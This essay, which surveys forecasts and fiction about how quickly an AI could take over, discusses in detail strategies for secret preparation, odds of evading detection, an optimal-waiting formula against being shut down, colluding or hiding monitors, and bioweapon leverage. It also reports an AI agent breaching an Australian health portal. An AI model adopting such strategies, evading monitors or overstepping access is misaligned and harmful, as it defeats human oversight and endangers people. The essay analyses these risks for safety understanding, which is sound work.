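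Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. The outside world moves at its own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and their laws get in the way, and the laws of physics are fixed. He expects these limits to matter most at first, and expects an AI to find ways around many of them over time, for example by inventing an experiment in a dish that replaces one on live animals.

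Some delays come from the lack of an idea, even when they look like waits for experiments. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool derived from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about this system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. A faster or cleverer thinker might have saved most of that time.

Amodei's essay is about curing diseases and reducing poverty, and a takeover would face different delays. An AI that ignored the law and other people's safety would not have to wait for permits or clinical trials. Amodei recognises this when he says that the human constraints apply to an AI that wants to respect them. But a great many people would try to stop a takeover, whereas nobody tries to sabotage a cure for cancer, and their resistance would cause delays of its own.

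### Ways around the waiting

Kelly's argument works best against plans that need new science. An AI whose plan relied on existing technology would have no experiments to wait for, but it would still have to wait for deliveries and people.

The AI could also complete the slow steps in secret. Of the 60 days in the earlier example, 58 might be quiet preparation and two an open attack. The plan would still take 60 days, but to everyone else the takeover would seem to take two.

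The disadvantage is that somebody may notice the preparation. As a rough guide, suppose an intruder who is still hidden is equally likely to be found on any given day. If the median time to discovery is 14 days, as for intrusions in general, the chance of staying hidden for 58 days is about 6%. If the median is 122 days, as for intrusions by spies, the chance is about 72%. The real chances may be higher, because the medians leave out intruders who were never found. They would be lower for a plan that required intrusions into many organisations, since one discovery could expose the rest.

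People may also complete some of the steps themselves. Companies already give AI agents computing power, payment accounts and access to their systems because this makes the agents more useful. If armies and factories do the same, an AI may have most of what it needs before it has any plan to take over. According to BetaKit, Christiano thinks that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, and that powerful AI could commandeer robots and other infrastructure. A takeover is therefore likely to take less time as people hand over more work to AI, even if the models stop getting faster.

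An AI would also choose its plan, so one workable plan without a slow step would be enough to make a quick takeover possible. Anyone arguing that a quick takeover is impossible therefore has to show that every workable plan contains a slow step. But a plan with few slow steps leaves little time for testing, so an AI that doesn't expect anyone to stop it may prefer a slower plan.

Finally, AI could speed up the slow steps. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI did all the thinking and robots did all the physical work. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to calculate how quickly such an economy could copy itself. With 2017 production methods, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows much more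 slowly, mainly because new factories are of little use without new workers. A $30,000 robot that did $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

Getting started would take longer, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. In 2025, Forethought described a similar industrial explosion, in which AI first raises output by directing human workers, before there are enough robots.

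Binder assumes no new technology, so a superintelligence that invented better machines could expand production faster than he estimates. He also argues that a few jobs only humans can do would not hold growth back much. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. His estimates assume that robots will soon be able to do nearly all physical work, which is far from certain, and that nobody is bombing the factories. Unlike an AI at war with humanity, one that people trusted could count on the factories being left alone, and it would not have to hide them, because their owners would be getting rich. So industry offers a route to control that is hard to reverse, but on Binder's figures it takes years.

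### Noticing, agreeing and acting

The speed of a takeover also depends on how long people take to respond. They have to notice that something is wrong, agree on what to do, and do it. Any of these can take longer than the attack.

Between about four and five one morning in June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

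| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the flaw in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |

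More than half of the delay came before anyone noticed. The Australian government's own systems never detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an inquiry will look into why. OpenAI found it only when it went back over billions of test and training runs. It then took another 29 days to tell the government, which it put down to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains. (The 84 days in that title count from 18 June, the date in the United States.)

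The breach did little damage, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. People would surely have reacted faster to an attack on a hospital or a power grid. But the preparations for a takeover might look as minor as this breach, so the slow response is a relevant precedent for that stage.

Everyone took the threat seriously when PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, needed emergency repairs for two flaws in October 2026. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that a developer had found signs of one of the flaws in 2024. The work stalled because nobody had yet found a way to exploit it and the maintainers could not agree on which of several fixes to adopt. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) adds that the team had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

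On 11 August, a researcher at the security company Calif reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run programs on other people's servers. The maintainers made the repair their top priority and planned to release it on 22 October. When information about the flaws leaked on 20 October, they moved the release up to 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

The defenders' agreement broke down near the end. The security company Chainguard published repaired software more than six hours before the official release, which let attackers study the changes while most users were still waiting. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* criticises people with early knowledge for rushing to publish first, which left everyone else exposed for longer.

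Once the repair was out, some defenders installed it quickly. Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* reports that a hosting company with 1,200 servers updated all supported versions of PHP in about three hours. The oldest versions, for which the company had to write its own repairs, took until the end of the next day. Other defenders disconnected before they had a repair, including London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and the website on which Australia's cyber security agency had posted its advice, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026).

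Attackers seemed to move even faster. On 17 October, four days before the repair, Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

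These counts probably exaggerate the danger. Webglobe, the hosting company, also saw thousands of suspicious requests, but most came from tools that check whether a server has the flaw. Lupa.cz dates the first confirmed break-in to 24 October, on a decoy server, and ITPro reported only a handful of real break-ins about three weeks after the repair. The flaws were hard to exploit in practice, so the defenders had more time than they thought. They might not have had those three days against a more capable attacker.

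So people can respond within hours if they know about a threat, have a fix and are free to install it. It took them more than two months from Calif's report, and about two years from the first signs, to reach that point. Agreeing on a response to a takeover would be harder than agreeing on a software update. According to BetaKit, Christiano expects it could be difficult to get enough people to support shutting AI systems down, especially if the systems interfere. Companies and countries that stop using AI also risk falling behind those that continue.

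Defenders can use fast models too. The engineers at OpenAI who diagnose faults with Sol Ultrafast still decide what to do and when to install a repair, so the formula for thinking and waiting also applies to them. If an incident takes ten hours, six for analysis and four for decisions and installation, a model 14 times as fast cuts the total to about four and a half hours, nearly all of it for the work people do.

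Defenders could cut the delay further by letting software act without asking, as the exchange did in 2010. Its five-second pause worked because people had agreed in advance on the conditions that would trigger it. A similar switch for AI agents might cut off their network access as soon as a monitor detected an intrusion. Each false alarm could halt the work of thousands of agents, so companies would be tempted to make the switch less sensitive. The monitor would probably also be an AI. Christiano expects people to rely increasingly on AI systems to review the work of other AI systems, which may be able to hide what they are doing. If the monitor missed the attack or took part in it, people would have to notice the attack themselves.

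## Published takeover timetables compared

Published scenarios differ widely in how long a takeover lasts. In some, the decisive stage takes hours, while in others the whole process takes about two years or happens so gradually that nobody could say when people lost control. In most of them, the AI thinks much faster than people. They differ in which event they count as the start and in what the AI has to wait for.

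### Secret preparation and an open strike

Bostrom set out the classic takeover sequence in *Superintelligence*. At first, human programmers do most of the work of improving an AI. The AI then becomes better at this than they are and improves itself rapidly. Next, it prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and pretending to cooperate. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps starting with a strike that removes anyone able to oppose it.

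Bostrom gave no lengths for these phases, but he considered what would make the secret one longer. An AI might gain power by manipulating politicians and markets or by hacking existing weapons. He thought this could be needlessly slow, because it would depend on the speed of human minds and bodies, and that molecular machinery would be faster. He reprinted a plan of Yudkowsky's in which an AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promise delivery in 72 hours, and gets somebody to mix what arrives. Delivery is the longest wait that the plan specifies. Kelly's objection to "thinkism" applies directly to this plan, because it assumes that the AI can design working molecular machines with hardly any experiments.

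Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares told a slower story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), though they did not offer it as a forecast. A company runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. By morning, Sable has the beginnings of a plan to escape the company's control. The run uses 3.2 million chip-hours, or about 365 years on a single chip. That figure measures total throughput, and any chain of thoughts in which each depends on the one before still has only 16 hours to run.

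The rest of the story takes much longer than that night. Sable copies itself to outside computers, gets money and recruits people. It later releases a virus that causes cancer, and people give AI more computing power to look for cures and more jobs to make up for a shortage of workers. A far more capable successor builds its own molecular technology only near the end. The book gives no firm dates for these events, but an epidemic, a search for cures and the construction of robots would take at least many months. Sable also delays making itself smarter, because it can't yet be sure that a smarter version would share its goals.

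In February 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. The two years start with the ordinary AI of that month, so they include the takeoff as well as the takeover. In his scenario, a model called U3 secretly takes control of its developer's computers long before the public sees an attack. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP interview released in August 2026, Lifland loosely recalled the later part of the strategy, in which the AI releases a biological weapon for which it already has vaccines and gives the vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. If survivors will work for the AI, it doesn't need a complete robot economy before it strikes.

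### Why the takeover in AI 2027 ends in 2030

The most detailed timetable is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Lifland co-wrote it. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its model Agent-4 in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. At that speed, a copy does nearly a year of a person's thinking in a week.

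These hardware assumptions are reasonable. Fifty times the speed of speech is about 150 tokens a second, half of what GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast offers. Together the copies would produce 45 million tokens a second, which would require about 450,000 H100 chips at 100 tokens a second each. It is less certain that a copy would finish whole tasks 50 times as fast as a person.

Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 15 million researchers, yet the authors have them speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, since experiments still have to wait for chips. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027. (A co-author's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, says early 2028.)

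Agent-4 has goals of its own by then, but it doesn't escape. Lifland explains in the interview that the leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped model would fall behind the models still inside them. It might also get caught, which would unite people against it. A model that stays can influence the training of its successor and wait for its users to hand over decisions. In the scenario, within months OpenBrain's staff let the AI make nearly all strategic choices because it is so much better at them, and the government then does the same.

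The scenario has two endings. In the one where the United States and China keep racing, both countries' AIs are misaligned. The countries agree to replace them with a joint system, Consensus-1, without realising that it serves the AIs' goals instead of their own. Humans may still have to approve decisions, but they have little real power. The AI directs people to build robots and factories, and the robots then build more of both.

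The takeover becomes public in 2030. Consensus-1 spends about three months covering open land with factories and solar panels. It then releases biological weapons that infect almost everyone without symptoms, and triggers them all at once. The stages of the scenario therefore differ widely in length.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 does the research (September 2027) | People can no longer regain control (about December 2027) | About 3 months |
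| Superintelligence (December 2027) | Attack on humanity (mid-2030) | About 2½ years |
| Unrestrained expansion (early 2030) | Attack on humanity (mid-2030) | About 3 months |
| The AI sets off the weapons | Most people are dead | Hours |

The AXRP host, Daniel Filan, asked why an AI so far ahead of people would take more than two years to finish taking over. Lifland replied that the authors had not thought much about the exact timing and did not feel strongly about it. They reasoned that the AI loses almost nothing by waiting, because it has the situation under control by the end of 2027 and can take its time building an industrial base that would run without people. Lifland considered a solar flare or an asteroid as possible reasons to hurry. He rejected the argument that an AI would rush because distant galaxies drift out of reach every year, since the galaxies lost are a tiny share of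 what it could have.

By Christiano's definition, the takeover in AI 2027 is complete by about the end of 2027, so people could not use the long delay before the deaths in 2030 to save themselves. The AI uses the power it already has to kill them. A takeover need not lead to such killing. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would require very little from it.

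AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a revised forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The ten-year delay results from a political decision, so it is not evidence of how fast an AI could take over once built.

Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI was 2028 when AI 2027 came out, and later slipped to about 2030. After METR's report on Anthropic, the group moved its forecasts earlier again. According to thezvi, the forecasters now expect an AI that can take over AI research during 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They put the speed-up from AI's help with research five months ahead of their scenario. Naam argues that progress is behind the scenario, which predicted that AI inside OpenAI would by now handle much longer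 tasks than it does. The two comparisons use different measures, research speed-up and task length, and neither tests the scenario's predictions for after 2027.

### Losing control without a seizure

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose power to AI without an attack. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government that taxes workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and one that depends on human soldiers can't ignore them entirely. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and fights the wars, these reasons weaken. People could still vote and complain, but they would have less leverage from withholding their labor, taxes or military service.

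The changes also reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn more by replacing workers can spend more on lobbying for rules that let them replace others. This process only requires AI to be cheaper or better than people at enough jobs, and each company and country to fear falling behind if it holds back. No AI needs to plan it, deceive anyone or think faster than a person.

Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable. The loss of control they describe moves as fast as people adopt AI, which could mean years in software and decades in institutions such as courts. Observers might recognise it only afterwards, when an attempt to reverse some decision failed.

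Some versions of this process could still end abruptly. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a world that comes to rely on influence-seeking AI systems, which behave well as long as that serves them. The decline might take years before a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack sets off failures that spread from one automated system to the next, perhaps within days, and leave people unable to recover.

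AI 2027 resembles Kulveit and colleagues' account more than its violent ending suggests. In both, people give up control to AI systems because the systems are useful and because rivals are using them. The main difference is that in AI 2027, Agent-4 and its successors have a plan and act together, so they can turn two years of growing dependence into permanent control.

### Christiano's dates, and what they imply about duration

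The best-known recent forecasts estimate when a takeover would begin. Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the text of his Hinton Lectures, that there is a high risk of a takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He had been much less worried two months earlier. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) gave a 4% chance of a takeover in the next year and 15% in the next three.

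In a podcast interview on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave his first one-year figure since the lectures, saying the risk was closer to 10% than to 1%. According to thezvi, he attributed his change of mind to how well AI systems were doing at research in mathematics and computer science, and to the evidence from METR and Anthropic.

| When in 2026 | Event | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
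|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | All things considered | 4% |
| September | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | All things considered | 15% |
| November | Takeover | 1 year | All things considered | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November | Takeover | 1 year | No precautions that slow development much | Well over 10% |
| November | Superintelligence | 1 year | No slowdown | About one third |
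| November | Takeover | None given | Fastest and easiest development possible | About one half |

The assumptions matter because news reports have mixed the estimates up. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, applied the coin flip to the next year or so. Christiano had attached no such deadline to it, and he expects development to be slower than in the case the coin flip describes. Wilkins also quotes him as giving "maybe 20 percent" for the chance that misaligned AI prevents normal life within a year. That figure covers collateral damage as well as a takeover, so it doesn't contradict the 10%. Christiano says he has no model behind any of these numbers and that they express a subjective opinion.

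None of the estimates is of how long a takeover would take, but the short ones set an upper limit. A takeover completed within twelve months must also begin within them, and according to Christiano, AI must first become considerably more capable. If superintelligence arrived in the eighth month, only four months would be left. In his September statement, Christiano did estimate the length of the takeoff, writing that full automation of AI research could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field had made in the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented. But he thought full automation might be several months to several years away.

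In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) summarises the order of events that Christiano fears. In this scenario, agents inside an AI company take control of the company and copy themselves out. Billions of copies then gain control of infrastructure that depends on the internet, and finally overthrow the American government. The first step resembles the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents took several days. There is no precedent for estimating how long the later steps would take.

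Christiano thinks companies should pause improvements to their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. He estimates that this would take months, possibly six to twelve, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). That is as long as the period in which he already sees a serious risk of takeover.

Ajeya Cotra of METR also expects the last stage to be quick. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that AI systems emerging from the feedback loop could "very quickly develop novel weapons" and easily defeat humanity. The magazine adds that most people in AI safety still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. It also reports that Cotra and Christiano are married, so their views are not wholly independent evidence. Lifland's worry about losing control within three to twelve months is another estimate of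 when a takeover would start. It refers to the point after which people could not change course, though in his group's scenario they might not notice for a long time afterwards.

### The same questions for each scenario

The table lists each account's assumptions. "Control lost" means the point at which people could no longer reverse events, even if they had not yet realised it.

| Account | Clock starts | Control lost | Time between them | Main waits | Thinking speed |
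|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI begins to prepare in secret | By the time it acts openly | Not given | New technology, or people it has to manipulate | No fixed ratio |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Sable's 16-hour run | No date | Probably many months or more | Money, outside chips, an epidemic, robots | 200,000 chips at once |
| Clymer | AI of February 2025 | By early 2027 | Up to 2 years, including takeoff | Better models, secret control of computers, a pathogen | Superhuman |
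| AI Futures Project | September 2027 | About December 2027 | About 3 months | A successor it can trust, then people's reliance on it | 50 times human |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI begins to replace people | No single moment | Not given | Adoption by companies and governments | Need not exceed human |
| Christiano's earliest case | November 2026 | By November 2027 | Up to 12 months, including takeoff | Better models, control of a developer, spread to outside systems | Much faster than human |

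Clymer's two years and Christiano's twelve months include the time to build a powerful enough AI, but the three months in AI 2027 start once that AI exists. Counting from mid-2025, when the AI 2027 story opens, people lose control after about two and a half years, longer than in Clymer's scenario.

### The view that institutions set the pace

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject the assumption that rapid progress in AI must change the world rapidly. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect changes in people's habits and organisations to determine how soon the effects arrive, and they don't assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence.

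One reason they give is a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that a program can check and on open-ended ones. Most steps in a takeover are open-ended, such as winning over a general or threatening a government. If skill at such tasks lags years behind skill at mathematics, a model could do most AI research without being able to carry out the rest of a takeover.

Christiano disagrees about how far training on checkable problems can go. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. The next few generations of models should help to settle the question. If they are much better at research but no better at negotiation or running a business, that will count against Christiano's dates.

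Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares the adoption of AI to that of electricity, which took about 40 years to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work around it. On this view, an AI might be able to run a ministry long before any ministry allowed it to.

This argument is strongest against scenarios in which people hand control to AI. AI 2027 depends on a company giving its AI nearly all strategic decisions within months, and on the government following soon after. Lifland thinks competition would force them to, because anyone who refused would get far less done than their rivals. Some organisations do change quickly under such pressure, such as the technology companies that now let AI write most of their code. Armies and ministries have less experience of letting software make decisions,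 and their mistakes do more harm.

The argument from slow adoption is weaker against an AI that takes what it needs without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone there adopting them. But slow adoption would still limit what such an AI could seize. An AI that controlled every computer in a country would have much less physical power if the country had few robots and operated its power stations manually. This is one reason why Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want more attention to society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

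Ege Erdil, a sceptic of a rapid takeoff whose calculations of inference speed appeared earlier, debated Kokotajlo in November. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil still gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needs a plan in either case.

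### Where the disagreement comes from

Thinking speed explains little of the spread in the timetables. If Consensus-1 thought 500 times as fast as a person instead of 50, its factories would still take about two years to build, unless the extra thought led to a faster way of building them. An AI that only had to outcompete human workers could displace them even if it thought at human speed.

A much larger part of the disagreement comes from physical technology. Bostrom thought that new technology could make a takeover faster, because it would free the AI from slow humans. Kelly's objection implies that developing it would make a takeover slower. Both could be right about different inventions. An AI might need only days if it can design a self-copying machine from existing data and get the parts by post. But a thousand rounds of laboratory work, at a day each, would take nearly three years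 if each round depends on the last. An AI that uses only existing technology avoids the experiments but still depends on people.

The scenarios also differ over whether the AI must be able to survive without people before it attacks them. In AI 2027, the AI spends most of the time between superintelligence and the attack building an industrial base that can run without people. Kokotajlo expects physical embodiment and infrastructure to be the main bottleneck once human-level AI exists in data centres, according to Rodriguez's summary of a 2025 interview. In Clymer's scenario, the AI can attack sooner because survivors work for it in exchange for protection, although for a period they could sabotage it.

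The remaining difference is whether an AI gains by waiting, and a simple model shows how much this can matter. Let f be the chance that a plan would fail if the AI acted today, and suppose that preparation reduces this chance at a rate g per month. In the meantime, people might discover the AI, shut it down or replace it, at a rate h per month. If it waits t months, its chance of success is

e^(−ht) × (1 − f · e^(−gt))

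The best time to wait is

t = (1/g) · ln[f · (g + h) / h]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The next table assumes a plan with an even chance of failing today (f = 0.5) and preparation that removes the remaining risk of failure at 20% a month (g = 0.2).

| Monthly risk of being stopped | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 2 months | 54% |
| 1% | 12 months | 85% |
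| 0.1% | 23 months | 97% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the best wait changes from nothing to almost two years without any change in the AI's intelligence or speed. AI 2027 assumes that people trust their AI and can no longer control it, so the risk of being stopped is close to zero and a long wait makes sense. An AI that expected to be discovered within weeks would have reason to act at once, even on a poor plan. Better monitoring could therefore make an attempted takeover faster and more likely to fail.

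Replacement may be a greater risk to the AI than discovery. Companies release new models every few months, and a model that lasts five months on average would face a replacement risk of about 20% a month. It can avoid this deadline if it can pass on its goals to the next model, as Agent-4 does. Lifland thinks the case for escaping is strongest for an AI that can't do this, because it will lose its influence whether or not it escapes.

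Competition between companies also complicates the choice. AI 2027 has one company well ahead of its American rivals, but its authors now think a close race is more likely. Rival AIs could overtake an AI that waited, or help people catch it, and either risk would favour acting early. But an early attempt would be harder if other companies had equally capable models watching for it. If those models were also misaligned, they might cooperate with the AI making the attempt, though Lifland is unsure whether they could.

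## How fiction and intuition picture machine speed

In most of the published scenarios, an AI prepares for months or years and the open attack is short. In the best-known films, the machine decides at once and then fights people for years. Far more people have seen such films than have read a forecast, so this section compares the fictional times with real ones and looks at how people judge the speed of machines in general.

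### Machines that decide at once

In *The Terminator* (1984), the soldier Kyle Reese describes a network of defence computers, later named Skynet, that became intelligent and saw all people as a threat. He says it "decided our fate in a microsecond" (quoted in Shmoop's *technology modernization quotes*).

No AI like today's could do this. Even on the fastest commercial service, generating a single token takes about 1,300 microseconds. Concluding only that people are a threat might take 40 milliseconds, and making a plan that considers how people would respond could take more than two minutes.

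*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives Skynet more time. It goes online on 4 August 1997, learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back. Twenty-five days is a believable length for a training run, but "geometric" could mean almost any speed. In 25 days, a system's ability would grow about 12-fold if it doubled every week and about 34 million-fold if it doubled every day. The missiles need about half an hour to reach Russia, so a faster decision would hardly make the destruction come sooner.

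In many films, a machine turns on people when it becomes self-aware, as Skynet does in The Terminator. But a language model can already describe itself as a program on a company's servers, and that ability doesn't give it a new goal.

In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), an engineer connects the computers of 96 billion planets, and a colleague asks the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies immediately, "Yes, now there is a God." When the engineer lunges for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. Unless signals in the story travel faster than light, this machine should be extremely slow. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy alone, so planets on opposite sides could not contribute to the same answer any sooner. Erdil made the same objection to a chip of two square kilometres.

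The robot Ultron, in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), takes longer than Skynet. He wakes in a laboratory, looks through files and the internet, and turns on his makers the same evening. His timing is the most realistic of the three, since the agent in the earlier time budget needed between 9 and 40 minutes. Ultron also starts with two things such an agent might lack: a sweeping goal from his makers, "peace in our time", and robot bodies in the building he can take over.

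### Machines that live faster

Other stories use speed to suggest what it is like to be a machine. In *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996), the android Data admits that an enemy's offer tempted him for 0.68 seconds and adds, "For an android, that is nearly an eternity." At 750 tokens a second, a language model could write about 380 words in that time, enough to set out the main arguments for and against the offer. At the standard 50 tokens a second, it could write only about 25 words.

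Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), chooses her name from a book of 180,000 names, which she says she read in two hundredths of a second. If each name is two tokens long, the book has 360,000 tokens. The eight-chip machine in the earlier example reads about 23,000 tokens a second, so it would need about 16 seconds to read the book.

Samantha later tells Theodore, the man who loves her, that she is talking to 8,316 other people at once. This is much easier than reading the book, though it sounds more impressive, because it requires throughput rather than serial speed. At 3 tokens a second, the pace of speech, those conversations need about 25,000 tokens a second in total. Four of the eight-chip machines could produce that if they had enough memory for all the conversations. Popular chatbots hold far more conversations at once.

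When Samantha leaves, she compares the relationship to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the gaps between the words seem almost infinite. Bostrom's falling teacup illustrates the same idea. To a mind 250 times as fast as a person's, a one-second pause would feel like about four minutes. But a language model does not wait through pauses, because it runs only when it has text to process. Between messages, it does no computing for that conversation, however long the gap.

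Harlan Ellison reversed the idea in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). A computer called AM, which has killed nearly everyone, distorts the last survivor's sense of time until he needs ten months to say the word "now".

The table compares the times in these stories with what one copy of a model could do in 2026. The writing figures assume 750 tokens a second.

| Work | Event | Time in the story | What a model could do in that time |
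|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* | Skynet decides to destroy humanity | 1 microsecond | Less than a thousandth of the work for one token |
| *Her* | Samantha reads a book of names | 0.02 seconds | Read about 230 of the 180,000 names |
| *Star Trek: First Contact* | Data considers betraying his crew | 0.68 seconds | Write about 380 words |
| *Terminator 2* | Skynet learns until it is self-aware | 25 days | Write about 1.6 billion tokens |

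The last figure is close to the 2 billion tokens that Anthropic's thousand agents wrote to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. So screenwriters have exaggerated how fast an AI makes a single decision, but an AI can still do an enormous amount of thinking in 25 days.

### Machines that take control by stages

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a novel by D. F. Jones, shows a takeover that advances as fast as humans give in. The American government gives a computer, Colossus, sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile, and the governments give in. Later, technicians secretly try to disarm the warheads, and Colossus responds by detonating some of them in their silos.

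Colossus can win without thinking quickly because it has the missiles, which people gave it before the story began, and the cooperation of the people it threatens. It doesn't need its own factories because those people keep running the power stations.

In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", from the mid-1960s, a worldwide telephone network becomes conscious and makes every phone ring. By the time the engineers agree to switch off the satellites that connect it, the satellites no longer respond to their commands. The story is about the time people need to notice, agree and act, and its characters have less than a day.

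Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) is closer to Bostrom's sequence of secret preparation followed by an open strike. An AI called Archos spreads a virus through the world's machines for about a year before they all turn on people at once.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots meant to serve people and guard them from harm gradually forbid everything dangerous, until people have nothing left to do. They do this without a strike or a war. The result resembles the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that Williamson's robots all follow the same directive.

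Gwern's "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) is an argument in the form of a story. He wanted to show a very fast takeoff that relied only on known kinds of neural network and the known effects of making them larger. He divided the story by elapsed time, in longer and longer units. A model in a routine experiment comes across writing about hostile AI, starts to reason as if it were the AI in those texts, and copies itself to outside computers. Its first steps take very little time because they all happen on existing computers. The later steps depend on technology nobody has built, so Kelly's objection to "thinkism" applies to them.

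### Why the war lasts so long

In the *Terminator* films, a machine takes a microsecond to decide to exterminate humanity but has not succeeded after 32 years of war. According to the first film's opening text, quoted in Shmoop's *Key quotes from The Terminator*, the war "had raged for decades". By the dates in the second film, it lasts from 1997 to 2029.

The combination makes sense as drama. An instant decision makes the machine frightening and spares the screenwriter from having to show its reasoning. But a plot needs a contest the audience can follow, with setbacks, narrow escapes and a chance of winning. If Skynet planned its attack as quickly as it decided to attack, there would be no time for that contest.

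Bostrom called the resulting distortion "good-story bias" in a 2002 article on human extinction. He pointed out that films hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, because nobody would enjoy watching it. People who judge what is likely by the stories they remember will therefore underestimate the likelihood of dull or hopeless outcomes. In *Transcendence* (2014), for example, a machine intelligence spreads copies of itself across the internet and makes a fortune on the stock market, yet a computer virus defeats it.

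Many scholars expect a real takeover attempt to succeed or fail quickly once it is in the open. Binder's estimate that a robot economy could double its output about once a year supports this view. If Skynet's factories grew at that rate while the survivors lived in ruins, its output would multiply about a thousandfold in ten years, so a fight that began close could not stay close for that long. Without such factories, Skynet would still need the people who had supplied its electricity and spare parts, and having destroyed them, it might not last a year. A long, even war is possible only if the machines can keep going for decades without growing much stronger.

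This argument covers only the open fighting, which films show at length. "Quickly" is a fair description of the fighting, but often not of the preparation, which films leave out and which can take years, as it does in *AI 2027*.

Films about robots have another reason to slow things down. The audience has to see the enemy as having intentions, and psychologists have found that this impression depends on pace.

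### The pace at which people see a mind

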